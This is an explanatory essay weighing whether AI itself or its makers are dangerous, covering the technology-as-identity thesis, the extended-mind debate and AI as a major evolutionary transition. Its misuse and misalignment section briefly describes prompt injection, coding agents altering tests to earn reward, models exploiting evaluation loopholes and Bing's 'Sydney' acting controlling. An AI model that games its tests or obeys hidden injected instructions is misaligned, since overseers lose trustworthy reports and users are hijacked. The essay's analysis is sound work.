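# Should we fear AI itself or the people behind it? The argument that technology is part of human identity

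## What does it mean to say that we should fear people and not machines?

According to the technology-as-identity argument, technology, including artificial intelligence (AI), is part of what human beings are, so people who fear AI as an alien rival are mistaken. Other writers give much the same advice for a different reason. They regard machines as tools and think that only a tool's makers and users can be dangerous. Supporters of both views can agree that we should fear people and not machines. Their opponents, including many AI safety researchers, think that an AI system can do serious harm that nobody intended.

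*Who Are We Now*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas's book on human identity, offers a test case in which seasonal labourers on a fruit farm lose their livelihood to a robotic picker. The robot can work round the clock, perhaps in a greenhouse with too much carbon dioxide for a person to breathe. The farm's owners had never given the labourers a stake in the business, and thought them disposable once they stopped being useful. At a Harvard event covered in Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025), Agüera y Arcas, who is Google's chief technology officer for technology and society, was still questioning whether AI is really separate from human intelligence.

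### Four readings of the fruit picker

His own reading starts from the **continuity claim** that technology, including AI, is part of what human beings are. He writes that robots grow out of civilisation the way hair and nails grow out of a body. On this view, it makes little sense to complain that robots are "taking our jobs", because the complaint treats robots as outsiders.

Agüera y Arcas then makes a different claim: "At issue is not the machine, but inequality among human beings." According to this **social-flaw claim**, the harms people fear from AI are really effects of human arrangements such as inequality, greed and the abuse of power. The order of events on the farm supports him, because the owners thought the labourers disposable before any robot arrived. He also argues that a government conducting mass surveillance betrays its citizens whether it uses human informants, as in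 communist East Germany, or AI-enabled cameras, as in Xinjiang. This comparison shows that the wrong can exist without AI, but AI could still make it larger, because a government that needs fewer informants can presumably watch more people.

The social-flaw claim does not depend on the continuity claim. Someone could see the robot as entirely foreign to humans and still blame inequality for the labourers' misery. Malik (2023) comes close to this position in *Moral outsourcing from humans to machines*. He thinks we should worry most about our fatalism and our blindness to how societies already use machine intelligence for political ends.

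The **tool claim** is that machines have no aims or values of their own, so danger lies only in the people who make and use them. On this view, when a robot takes someone's job, it does so because a person chose to buy it and switch it on. A musician writing for the website Edge expressed the idea in the title *Amplifiers/Implementers Of Consciously-Directed Human Choices*. The slogan "Guns don't kill people, people kill people" relies on the same idea.

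The last claim is the **hazard claim**, that an AI system can itself cause serious harm that no maker or user intended. The fruit farm example tells us almost nothing about this claim. The robot did exactly what the owners bought it for, and the labourers lost their income because the owners stopped hiring. The robot's arm might swing the wrong way and break somebody's wrist, but ladders and boilers also injure people without anyone intending it, and nobody would dispute the hazard claim if it meant no more than that. The dispute is about harm that comes from a system's own choice of actions, and the book's author describes the farm robots as asocial machines for intensive, repetitive labour. The example suits the social-flaw claim well, but we need a different sort of machine to examine the hazard claim.

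### Agents, misuse and misalignment

An **agent** is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and chooses its own actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines agents more fully as systems that make plans to achieve goals, adapt when outcomes are uncertain, and act on their surroundings with little or no human oversight, for example by creating files, taking actions on the web or delegating work to other agents.

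Suppose a company asks an AI agent to cut its bill for rented computers. The agent lists the machines, works out which ones look idle, shuts those down and checks the new bill. A person set the goal, but no person decided which machines to shut down. If one of them held the only copy of the payroll records, the company has suffered a loss that nobody chose. Calling the system an agent means that it picked the steps, and implies nothing about consciousness or rights.

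**Misuse** is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes it as "almost by definition, intentional", and adds that people who misuse a system try to avoid detection. This makes misuse hard to test for in advance, since a user can lead an agent to a harmful result through a series of tasks that each look innocent. In the Singapore Consensus, for example, Bengio and colleagues recount that the developer Anthropic reported the misuse of its model in a largely automated set of cyberattacks in 2025. The person responsible may also be someone other than the system's user. In a "prompt injection", an outsider hijacks someone else's agent by hiding instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a web page.

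**Misalignment** occurs when a system pursues aims that its makers and users did not want it to have. For example, developers who want working programs might train a coding agent by rewarding it whenever its program passes a set of tests. The agent may instead learn to alter the tests, because that also earns the reward. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that it has become more common for models to exploit loopholes in evaluations. This is the same general kind of behaviour, though exploiting a loophole in a test is far from catastrophic.

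The word "aims" will bother anyone who accepts the tool claim, since on that view machines have none. For most purposes, it can mean that a system keeps choosing actions that lead to a certain result and finds another way when it is blocked. According to the Singapore Consensus, researchers who work on alignment, the effort to make a system's behaviour, goals and values match what people intended, tend to concentrate on behaviour. Whether a machine's aims involve anything more is a real question, but a company that has lost its records doesn't need to answer it before dealing with the loss.

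Some unintended harms are errors rather than misalignment, such as when a chatbot invents a court case. The International AI Safety Report groups unreliability and loss of control together as "malfunctions", separate from malicious use and from "systemic" risks, which include effects on the labour market. The case of the fruit picker belongs with the systemic risks. It is not misuse, because the owners did not buy the robot to hurt anyone, nor is it misalignment, because the robot pursued no aim that they would have rejected.

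### Cause, blame and prevention

"Fear people and not machines" can be an answer to three questions:

- What caused the harm?
- Who is to blame for it?
- Where is the best place to prevent it?

The cause of a harm, the person to blame for it and the best place to prevent another may all be different, though people often argue as though one answer settled all three. Suppose a hotel guest is scalded in the shower because a thermostat in the basement stuck and let the boiler overheat. The manager is to blame for skipping two inspections to save money. But the best place to prevent the next scald may well be the shower, where a mixing valve can limit the temperature whatever the boiler does. If a spiteful employee had instead turned up a working thermostat, the cause and the culprit would be different, but the hotel should still fit the valve.

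On the fruit farm, the robot and the inequality were both causes of the harm to the labourers. They would probably have worked another season if nobody had built the picker, and it could have made them richer if they had owned a share of the farm. Since the robot also made a difference, Agüera y Arcas's remark that inequality is the "real problem" makes more sense as advice on prevention, namely that the next machine need not ruin anyone if the gains are shared.

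Blame is harder to assign because, as he concedes, the owners may feel they have little choice if all their neighbours are upgrading. An owner who refuses might only go out of business a little later, and the labourers would lose their jobs anyway. A remedy therefore has to cover every farm at once. In Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his later book *What Is Intelligence?*, he argues that rules and norms could deal with many abuses of AI by taking certain choices out of competition, as they did with child labour in factories. He admits that this is difficult while the economy is global and most laws are national.

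In AI safety, too, the people who can prevent a harm may not be the people to blame for it. If someone uses a model to help design a dangerous pathogen, that person is to blame. Yet one of the priorities in the Singapore Consensus is to screen orders for commercially made DNA, a safeguard that relies on firms that neither built the model nor wished anyone harm. Preventing harm from AI agents falls to developers, the businesses that deploy the agents, cloud providers and open-source projects. Bengio and colleagues conclude that none of them can make an agent reliable and secure alone.

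They also report that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, which favours the people-first side, and they call for stronger incentives and more accountability for developers. This is good evidence that human negligence is a major factor. It does not show that the systems need no safeguards of their own, just as the manager's negligence does not make the valve pointless. Malik warns of the opposite mistake. He says people have come to see the machine as the one who acts and themselves as its victims, and so they overlook the humans who chose to deploy it. A machine can be one of the causes of a harm even when its owners bear all the blame.

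### Why the continuity and tool claims conflict

The tool claim and the continuity claim both lead to the advice not to fear the machine, but their premises conflict. The tool claim separates people from machines and attributes all the danger to people, while the continuity claim denies that the two are separate. If AI is part of us, then "only people are dangerous" no longer implies that AI is safe, because AI now counts among the people. If AI is a mere tool, it is part of us only in the way a hired car is, as something we depend on for a while and can return. The technology-as-identity argument requires a closer bond, in which AI is so much our own that it could not confront us as a rival.

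Agüera y Arcas recognises the conflict and calls it a mistake to regard technology as a mere "tool". In *Evolutionary Transition* he criticises those who believe that computers are by definition incapable of agency, and writes that AIs are crossing the threshold from tool-like things to agents in their own right. The Stranger's *AI Is Not an Other AI Is Us* (2023) reports his claims that AI is us and that it is not simply a tool, but accepts the second less readily, arguing that a tool already changes its user as a dam changes the beaver. Biologists call this niche construction, in which a creature alters its surroundings, which then shape it.

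This is a sensible middle position, and it lets us keep calling AI a "tool", but I doubt that it supports the claim that the danger lies only in the user. If a tool changes its user, then some of what the user goes on to do is due to the tool, and so is some of the danger. There is some evidence that AI has this effect. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) cites a study in which people wrote with a chatbot's help, and both their texts and their own opinions shifted towards what the model suggested. The report adds that the strength and persistence of people's over-reliance on automated advice seem to vary with the task, so a single study is limited evidence.

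A defender of both claims could reply that AI is perhaps like a hand, which is part of me but has no aims of its own. That would be consistent, and it may even be right about the fruit picker. But it fits agents badly, because my hand does not decide which of my employer's computers to shut down. Someone who has already granted that AI systems act as agents cannot give this reply. He may still be right that AI is part of humanity, but he has given up the tool claim's reason for thinking the machine harmless, and he needs a separate answer to the hazard claim.

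### Two senses of fear

"Fear" can mean an emotion, such as the unease that some people feel when a machine starts to move by itself, or a judgement that something is dangerous. People often have one without the other. A nervous passenger may know that the flight is safe, and a night watchman may feel no unease around chemicals that he knows could kill him.

*The real reason we're afraid of robots* (2020), a Los Angeles Times opinion piece, traces our fear of robots to the different rules we instinctively use to understand objects and people. We expect a ball to move only when something touches it, and a person to get up and go to the refrigerator unprompted. A robot that sets off on its own would fit neither expectation. The explanation is plausible, but it has no bearing on whether the robot is safe, since people might feel the same unease about a harmless toy.

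Agüera y Arcas makes both sorts of claim. He traces many anxieties about AI to an inherited concern with dominance and rank, which is a theory about the emotion. He also ranks a hostile superintelligence as a greater risk than a giant asteroid but a far smaller one than nuclear war or climate change, which is a judgement of danger. Checking this ranking would require evidence about what AI systems can do and how they behave, not about the history of primate hierarchies. This second sort of judgement belongs to risk assessment, whose main purpose, according to the Singapore Consensus, is to understand how severe and how likely a potential harm is.

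Fearing AI *as such* is best understood as judging that a system is dangerous because of what it can do and tends to do, so that a serious risk would remain even if its makers and users meant well and took ordinary care. The standard is ordinary care because people with perfect foresight would never release a dangerous system, so a standard of perfection would make every accident a human failing by definition. The judgement doesn't require thinking the machine is malicious, and it can be true of one system and false of another. It is probably false of the fruit picker but might be true of an agent with the power to shut down a hospital's computers.

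## Why would anyone say that technology is part of what we are?

Agüera y Arcas's comparison of robots with hair and nails makes the continuity claim vivid but gives little reason to believe it. Supporters of the continuity claim have argued for it in three ways. Some argue from history that fire and tools shaped the human body and brain. Others argue that tools are outgrowths of human organs and senses. The boldest argue that some tools are literally parts of a mind. Each argument needs its own evidence, and a person can accept one while rejecting the others.

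### Fire, tools and the human body

*As a human, I don't do technology, I am technology*, a 2017 essay in The Conversation, proposes that technology is what humans are, not merely something they have or do. Much of its evidence is historical. Our ancestors made stone tools and cooked over fires before they were human, and researchers have linked the growth of the brain to cooking, which let people digest food faster and gave them time for other things. The futurist Jamais Cascio argued similarly from history in *Not Giving Up* (2011), writing that people and their technologies have evolved together for hundreds of thousands of years.

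The best-known version of the cooking hypothesis comes from the primatologist Richard Wrangham. Cooking softens food and releases more of its energy, so an animal that cooks can manage with smaller teeth and a shorter gut and use the energy it saves for a larger brain. Wrangham thinks this explains the body of *Homo erectus*, which appeared nearly two million years ago. Critics object that the oldest widely accepted traces of controlled fire are only about a million years old, and that hearths became common much later. Some think early humans got the extra energy from raw meat, which they sliced and pounded with stone tools.

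The continuity claim could be true with either result, since a stone knife is technology too. Its supporters need dated tools and fossils to show that some technology came before the bodily changes.

The claim that technology is part of us is harder to support than the claim that it has shaped us. Malaria has also shaped the human body, but we don't consider the malaria parasite part of humanity. The sickle-cell gene spread where malaria was common because it protects its carriers against the disease.

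The French philosopher Bernard Stiegler had an answer to this sort of objection. In *Technics and Time* (first volume 1994), he argued that humans and "technics", his word for tools and techniques, came into being together, so there was never a finished human being for tools to influence. He retells the Greek myth in which Epimetheus gives claws, fur and speed to the animals and has nothing left for humans, so Prometheus has to steal fire for them. A worked flint also preserves some of its maker's skill, which a child can then learn even though genes don't carry it. On this view the comparison with malaria fails, because people would still be people without the parasite, but not without any tools or techniques.

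Archaeological evidence alone can't settle whether Stiegler is right, because the answer depends heavily on what we count as human. Even if he is right, his claim is about technology as a whole. Humans may be unable to exist without tools of some kind but still able to do without any particular one, as they did without chatbots until very recently.

### Tools as outgrowths of organs

In 1877, the German philosopher Ernst Kapp argued that tools are outgrowths of the body. He thought people unconsciously project their organs into what they make, so that a hook copies a bent finger, a bowl a cupped hand, and a telegraph line the nerves. Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian media theorist, gave his *Understanding Media* (1964) the subtitle *The Extensions of Man*. He treated the wheel as an extension of the foot, clothing of the skin, and electric technology of the central nervous system.

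Supporting a claim like this requires showing that the tool's maker copied the organ, or at least that the tool does the organ's work. This is fairly easy for the hook but much harder for the refrigerator, or for the wheel, since no part of the body spins on an axle. A theorist who tried hard enough could probably match any device to an organ, but we would then learn very little about the device from the match.

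It is also unclear how long an outgrowth remains part of the person. My hair, for example, is hardly part of me once it has been cut off. McLuhan also thought that extensions could be harmful. He compared them to amputations because he believed that people go numb to whatever part of themselves they have extended.

### Otto's notebook

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) argues that some tools are parts of a mind. One of its examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape in the imagination takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while rotating it on the screen takes about 300, including 200 to select the button. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who calculated these times, also found evidence that players often rotate a shape on the screen to find out whether it will fit. In those cases, pressing the button helps them work out the answer,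 as imagining the rotation would have done.

Clark and Chalmers use cases like this to support a rule that philosophers call the parity principle. They argue that if part of the world does a job we would readily call thinking inside the head, it is part of the thinking wherever it happens. The rule means we can't exclude something from the mind just because it lies outside the skull, but it doesn't make every useful thing part of someone's mind.

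"The Extended Mind" then applies the argument to belief as well as thinking. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in the notebook, and walks to 53rd Street. Inga believed that the museum was there even before she remembered it. Since the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, he also believed it before he opened the notebook.

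Clark and Chalmers argue that it takes "one step too many" to explain Otto's walk by saying he believed only that the address was in his notebook, just as it would to explain Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory. They also imagine a twin of Otto, identical from the skin inwards, who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. The twin walks to 51st Street, and only the notebook can explain the difference.

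They list four features of the case that make it natural to call the entry a belief:

- constancy: where the notebook is relevant, Otto rarely acts without consulting it
- availability: he can get at the information without difficulty
- endorsement: he automatically accepts what he finds
- past endorsement: he consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is there because he did

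They are unsure whether past endorsement is necessary, since people may be able to pick up beliefs without noticing, but they regard the other features as crucial. They also allow that experiences may depend on the brain alone. Even so, they conclude that Otto himself is best regarded as a biological organism together with its outside resources. Their version of the continuity claim is much more specific than anything in the prehistory of cooking, because they identify which object is part of which person and explain why.

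### Can a pencil be part of a mind?

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke in which someone asks why the pencil thought that two and two make four, and Clark answers that it was coupled to the mathematician. They object that Clark infers that an object is part of a thinker's mind from the fact that it is closely connected to the thinker, a mistake they call the coupling-constitution fallacy. For instance, the nerves that make a muscle contract are closely connected to the muscle, but they are not part of it.

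Adams and Aizawa also propose their own test, which is that thinking must involve meaning that does not depend on convention. A stop sign means "stop" because people agreed that it should, but a thought about a tree is about a tree without any such agreement. Ink in a notebook lacks this second kind of meaning. Clark objected that people can think by picturing the overlapping circles of a Venn diagram, whose meaning is a convention. Adams and Aizawa replied that convention explains what the circles mean on paper, and that a mental picture of them may get its meaning in some other way.

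Their other evidence is that brains process information on different principles from DVD players, cameras and phones. They say this is why a brain can handle language and recognise faces while the devices can't. These examples are out of date, since a phone can now recognise its owner's face and a chatbot can handle language. The machines may still work on different principles from the brain, but this is now harder to tell from what they can do.

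Clark answered the joke in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* with the example of a monkey looking at a spiral. It would be crazy to say that a single neuron in the monkey's visual system thinks there is a spiral there, yet the neuron is part of an animal that does see one. Likewise, the pencil needn't think to be part of a larger system that does. The conditions on availability and trust are meant to determine when an object belongs to such a system. Clark adds that his critics need some kind of coupling too, because even if an object is of the right sort to be part of a mind, something has to determine whose mind it is part of.

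This answers the joke, but it relies heavily on the conditions, and a critic can still doubt that they are strict enough. Zed Adams and Chauncey Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, agree with Clark that there is no fallacy, but they require the system as a whole to take responsibility for what it does with meanings. We can easily imagine Otto doing this for his notebook. If he arrives at the wrong street, he will presumably admit that he was mistaken and correct the entry.

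### A chatbot in place of the notebook

Suppose Otto replaces the notebook with a chatbot on his phone. If he asks it before every errand, he satisfies the constancy condition, at least for errands, but someone who consults it once a fortnight about a recipe does not. It probably doesn't matter whether the user could have managed without it. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, discuss people who use pen and paper to multiply 777 by 999, although some could do it in their heads. If the paper counts as part of the thinking for those who need it, Smart and colleagues see no reason why it shouldn't count for the others.

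Availability looks easier to satisfy, since the phone is in Otto's pocket. The philosopher Kim Sterelny objected that a notebook is too exposed to count as part of a mind. According to *Shifting boundaries, extended minds*, he worried that Otto might drop it in a puddle or that an enemy might add false entries, though he later softened the objection. Clark and Chalmers had already pointed out that a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain too. A chatbot has the further weakness that it may answer the same question differently on another day, or after its developer updates it, whereas the notebook's 53rd Street entry will be the same tomorrow. If the answer isn't settled until Otto asks, it is hard to say what he believed beforehand.

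The endorsement condition is more of a problem. In a later version, which Adams and Aizawa quote, Clark says that people should usually accept the information without the critical scrutiny they give to other people's opinions. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* reports that he therefore doubted that having Google on a phone would be enough, since people evaluate search results. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) applies the same reasoning to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. It argues that people should not automatically accept what these models produce, so a well-used one is "consulted, not extended".

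But plenty of people don't use chatbots well. *Lighthouse* (2026), a paper on a chatbot for civil rights archives, cites earlier research in which citations significantly increased users' trust in an answer, even when the citations were random. It also describes sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to agree with users who are wrong. Otto meets the endorsement condition if he accepts what he reads, whether or not he should. So the chatbot comes closest to being part of the mind of a credulous user, who is also the easiest to mislead.

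An ordinary chatbot doesn't meet the condition of past endorsement, because it composes new sentences that its user has never seen, let alone accepted. A chatbot that draws on the user's own notes would come closer. Smart and colleagues built a similar chatbot, "Digital Andy", from 58 of Clark's publications. When a user asks it a question, a program finds relevant passages and passes them to a language model, which writes the answer. Asked who Otto was, the model in its default setting talked about the Germanic origins of the name, but when given the passages it correctly identified the man in the thought experiment. If Otto filled such a store with his own notes, he would have endorsed the notes at some point, but not the answers the model wrote from them.

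A typical chatbot therefore falls short of the notebook, though perhaps not by much for someone who uses it constantly and trusts it. Some writers think the old categories fit badly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* instead uses the term "AI extenders", which José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold introduced in 2019. The term doesn't require automatic endorsement. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) propose "midtended" cognition, which lies between creating a thing by one's own intention and extending one's thinking into an outside process. An example may be a person who starts a sentence, accepts the ending that an AI system suggests and then decides that this is what she meant.

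### Can an extension act without its user?

Otto reads the address before he walks, but an agent can act before its user reads anything. If an employee tells an agent to cut the bill for rented computers and goes to lunch, it may shut down a machine while she is away. She can satisfy the constancy condition by using the agent for every bill, and a readable log of its actions would partly satisfy the availability condition. But endorsement can't work as it usually does, because the agent acted on its judgement that the machine was idle without her considering it. She hadn't endorsed that judgement in the past either. She had accepted the goal, and perhaps the agent's general competence, which is very different from believing that this particular machine was idle.

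A defender of the continuity claim might point out that my heart is part of me even though I don't decide when it beats. But the heart is part of me as an organ of my living body. The agent has no such connection to the employee, so it would have to qualify as part of her mind, and it doesn't meet the conditions for that.

A better objection comes from Clark and Chalmers, who see no reason in principle why other people could not be part of someone's mind. A waiter might store my beliefs about my favourite meals, and a secretary or an accountant might hold other beliefs of mine. Secretaries and accountants do a great deal while their employers are away, so the ability to act alone doesn't rule out being an extension of somebody.

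Even so, the accountant is an extension of me only in some ways. If I rely without question on the figures she keeps, they may count as part of what I believe. But if she moves my savings into a friend's restaurant, I didn't make that decision, however much I trusted her. Similarly, the records an AI agent keeps for a user could be an extension of the user's memory, but if it chooses to shut down a machine the user had never thought about, that choice is not an extension of the user's will. The user may still be to blame for giving the agent too much power, just as I may be to blame for my choice of accountant.

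Smart and colleagues raise a related difficulty, which they call the agency problem. They ask whether Digital Andy's language model is itself an extended system, with the stored passages as its notebook. Otto decides to look something up, and the result affects what he does. In Digital Andy, a separate program looks up the passages and the model just receives them, so it is unclear whether the program is part of the model's extended system or the model is part of the program's. Smart, the lead author, concludes that Digital Andy probably doesn't qualify, though according to a note, the three authors don't all agree about how much the problem matters.

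They also describe newer systems in which the model itself decides when to consult an outside source. These avoid the agency problem, because the model is now doing what Otto does. But that is a problem for the view that agents are extensions of their users. An agent that decides for itself when to search a database or run a program is more like Otto than like his notebook, so if anything has been extended, it may be the agent.

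### Belonging and danger

Even if an AI system passed every test and was as much a part of its user as Otto's notebook is of Otto, it could still harm her. An addiction works through a person's own desires. A tumour grows from the patient's own cells and competes with healthy tissue for nutrients, so a part of us can also be something like a rival. The technology-as-identity argument therefore also needs the false premise that what belongs to us can't seriously threaten us.

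The essay in The Conversation argues that the technological power that let humans conquer the planet "now threatens our very existence", citing nuclear war, climate change and AI among the dangers. Stiegler likewise saw technics as a *pharmakon*, a Greek word for both a remedy and a poison. The essay argues that because we are technological by nature, we should ask what it means to be responsible, mature and wise technological beings.

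Cascio is more reassuring. He rejects both the fear that technology will destroy our humanity and the hope that it will replace us with something better, because both imply that people have no say in the future. He also recalls that the phone line kept failing while he debated the computer scientist Bill Joy, who had warned that new technologies could wipe us out. His case has some force against fatalism but is weak as an argument about danger, since people who have a say in the future can choose badly, and an unreliable machine can still be deadly.

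A closer bond with technology creates new ways to harm people. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes matter morally as much as interfering with their person. On this view, a company that wiped the notes Otto relied on would have damaged his memory, even if the terms of service allowed it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* lists three risks that AI extenders pose more than notebooks and calculators do: users' abilities may weaken, users may become dependent, and somebody may manipulate them through the system. All three become more serious as users rely more on the system.

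The continuity claim can rule out one reason for fear, that AI must be dangerous because it is foreign to us. It may also affect what we can do about a danger once we have found one. An employer can quickly dismiss a bad contractor, but a person who can no longer keep track of his medicines without a chatbot can't safely delete it, even after learning that it makes mistakes.

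## Is AI part of humanity in the same way?

Clark and Chalmers wrote about one man and his notebook, while Agüera y Arcas makes a claim about the whole species. He believes that humanity already thinks as a collective and that AI is the latest thing to join it. He thinks this resembles the great mergers in the history of life, such as the one that gave our cells their mitochondria. If he is right, AI would belong to humanity as mitochondria belong to a cell, whether or not a chatbot passes the tests that Clark and Chalmers applied to the notebook.

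Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, which sells AI, so he has a professional interest in the answer. *AI Is Evolving* (2025), which he wrote with Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, gives a shorter version of the view. They add that their views are not necessarily the company's. Their jobs are a reason to read the argument closely, but they don't make it wrong, and Google is unlikely to have asked Agüera y Arcas to write that AI's very nature may be incompatible with capitalism.

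### The argument in six steps

The fullest version is in Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*. Agüera y Arcas doesn't number his premises there, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Human intelligence is collective. Our achievements belong to large groups of people, along with the tools, crops and animals they live with.
2. Language models distil the record that this collective has left behind, so they are human intelligence too.
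3. A few times in the history of life, independent things have joined to make a larger whole. Biologists call these events major evolutionary transitions.
4. The arrival of AI is another such transition, with people and machines as the partners.
5. The partners depend on each other, and there is no ladder of rank between them for AI to climb.
6. AI is therefore no alien rival, and people who expect it to enslave or exterminate us are mostly worrying about the wrong thing.

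In *Who Are We Now?* (2023), Agüera y Arcas had already argued that "we" should include the planet's other living things and all its factories, tools and robots. He drew on James Lovelock, the scientist known for the Gaia hypothesis that the Earth and its living things form one self-regulating system. Lovelock regarded a nuclear power plant as a product of evolution, like a zebra. He also predicted that humans and machines would not go to war "because we need each other".

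### What a language model inherits

Individuals know much less than we tend to assume. Agüera y Arcas cites a 2006 experiment in which most people could not draw where a bicycle's frame, pedals and chain go, even if they owned one and rode it often. He also contrasts New Yorkers, who could not survive without the city's supply chains, with the Pirahã of the Amazon. According to a report he quotes, the Pirahã can walk into the jungle with no clothes or tools and come out three days later with baskets of food.

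He and Manyika conclude that "we are a superorganism". Biologists treat this as an open question. According to *Human societal development* (2023), some scientists have suggested since the mid-1990s that human society is becoming a new kind of individual made up of people. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to a journal issue on the subject, calls attempts to describe such an individual speculative, because it may not exist or may only be starting to emerge.

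Crops and animals also fit the claim less well than people do. Wheat feeds mathematicians but takes no part in their reasoning, so people and their crops may be one system for staying alive without being one system for thinking. This objection is weaker for language models, which do help with mathematics.

Developers train a language model mainly by having it predict the next word in enormous amounts of human writing. Agüera y Arcas concludes that, whether or not AIs are like individual people, "they are human intelligence". He has a point. Unlike a machine from another star, a language model shares a background with us, and it can describe coconuts and flush toilets only because people wrote about them.

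However, the human record includes blackmail as well as tenderness. Agüera y Arcas accepts that a model can act jealous, controlling and possessive, as "Sydney", the alter ego of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, did in 2023. He thinks models need to understand such behaviour to deal with us. He may be right, but that means we can infer very little from a system's human origins about how safely it will behave.

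The description also fits some parts of a model's training better than others. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika note that developers usually go on to use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results. A coding agent may learn this way to alter its tests without having copied the trick from anyone's writing. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika also want future models to keep learning from their own actions, because there is only so much to learn from the internet. If that research succeeds, less and less of what AI systems know will come from the human record.

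The only reason given for calling a language model part of humanity was what it had read. A defender could answer that children also learn from experience and remain human, but we don't call a child human because of what she has read.

### Does AI qualify as a major transition?

The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry set out the theory of major transitions in 1995. They listed eight, beginning with the first enclosed populations of replicating molecules and ending with human societies and language. Complex cells, many-celled bodies and insect colonies with sterile workers came in between. Agüera y Arcas takes three marks of a transition from them:

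- things that could once replicate alone now replicate only as parts of a larger whole
- the parts divide the labour between them
- new ways of storing and passing on information appear, which lead to new forms of selection

The complex cell has all three. Mitochondria descend from a free-living bacterium that moved into another cell and came to supply much of that cell's energy. They can now copy themselves only inside cells, and their genes pass to the next generation together with the cell's own.

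People and AI systems divide labour, but so do a farmer and a tractor. The case that AI is a new way of storing information is stronger. A model stores what it has learned in billions of numbers, and an engineer can copy them exactly onto another machine, which nobody can do with a brain. Developers also apply a kind of selection when they keep the versions that perform well and drop the others.

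The problem is replication. People can still have children without AI, and AI models don't have offspring in the ordinary sense. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) describes today's language models as systems that persist and accumulate changes through retraining but don't reproduce independently. He sees two ways this could change. AI lineages that replicate might enter partnerships with people, much as the bacterium did with its host. Or AI systems might become so much a part of how children develop that each generation passed them on to the next, and selection began to act on the person and the system as a pair.

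How much this matters depends on how a major transition is defined. In an earlier paper, *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), Rainey separated transitions that change how information is stored from those that also create a new unit for selection to act on. AI is a plausible example of the first kind, but so far only a candidate for the second. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) reports that critics thought the original list of eight transitions lacked unity, and that attention has since shifted to the emergence of new evolutionary individuals, so being important is not enough for an innovation to qualify.

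Agüera y Arcas's wording varies. He writes that the emergence of AI "marks" a major transition, then that AI "may represent" one, and in a note that he believes it will "soon meet that bar". The claim in the note is the easiest to defend. In the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, Rainey and his colleague Michael Hochberg likewise suggest that humans and AI could one day function as a single evolutionary individual. This idea is still speculative.

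Even a completed transition would not necessarily produce one mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what more a human–AI composite would need to think as an individual if it were already one in some evolutionary respects. A lichen, for example, is a fungus and an alga living as one body, but nobody supposes that they share a point of view.

### Can partners in a symbiosis harm each other?

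Agüera y Arcas expects peace mainly because AI systems rely on people, wheat, cows and human culture even more than we do. He also says that they are not apes competing for status and have no reason to steal our food.

That is true today, but he also predicts that AI will be able to do any kind of information work and, with robot bodies, a huge range of physical work. Machines that could run the power stations and chip factories would need people much less. They might still need human culture to learn from, but a stored copy could be enough. Mutual need can keep the peace only while it lasts, and even then it is no guarantee, since business partners who depend on each other can still fall out.

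Past evolutionary transitions also give us some reason to worry about merging with AI. A human mitochondrion has kept only 37 genes, whereas free-living bacteria usually have thousands. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) describes this as a repeated pattern in which the lower-level units become simpler over time. Formerly independent things can no longer survive and reproduce on their own, which Agüera y Arcas and Manyika call the "price of aggregation". If people and AI are merging, people may be the ones who become simpler and lose their independence.

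A merger does not end conflict either. Mitochondria and their host cells merged more than a billion years ago, and their interests still conflict. Most flowering plants pass on mitochondria through their seeds but not their pollen. A mitochondrial mutation that stops a plant from making pollen therefore does the mitochondria no harm, and it helps them spread if the plant makes more seed as a result. Such mutations have arisen in many species, and genes in the cell nucleus have evolved that restore pollen production. Mice carry a stretch of DNA called the t haplotype that disables sperm lacking it. Biologists call such DNA a selfish genetic element because it can spread even though it harms the animal that carries it.

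Cancer is the most familiar conflict between a part and the whole, and in a few species it passes from one animal to another. Rainey's examples include a venereal tumour in dogs and a facial tumour in Tasmanian devils. Each began in the tissues of one animal and then became a separate evolving population that preys on others of the same species. Like the hair and nails in Agüera y Arcas's comparison, the devils' tumour grew out of a living body.

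Rainey also points out that a lineage can start this way and later become part of the whole. In experiments with microbes, mutant cells that exploited simple groups could, under the right conditions, become the groups' means of reproduction. So AI's origin in humanity leaves open whether it is a cancer or part of the whole, and we can tell which only from the details of the relationship.

Agüera y Arcas knows that symbiosis can be miserable. He denies that battery chickens are winners just because they are numerous. He cites the anthropologist James C. Scott, who argued that wheat dominated the farmer at least as much as the farmer dominated wheat. Farming allowed many more people to live, but over the past ten thousand years it did terrible damage to the health and freedom of individuals. Agüera y Arcas estimates that we escaped widespread serfdom only in the last century or two. If AI joins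 us on similar terms, the population of the combined system might grow enormously while most of the people in it live worse.

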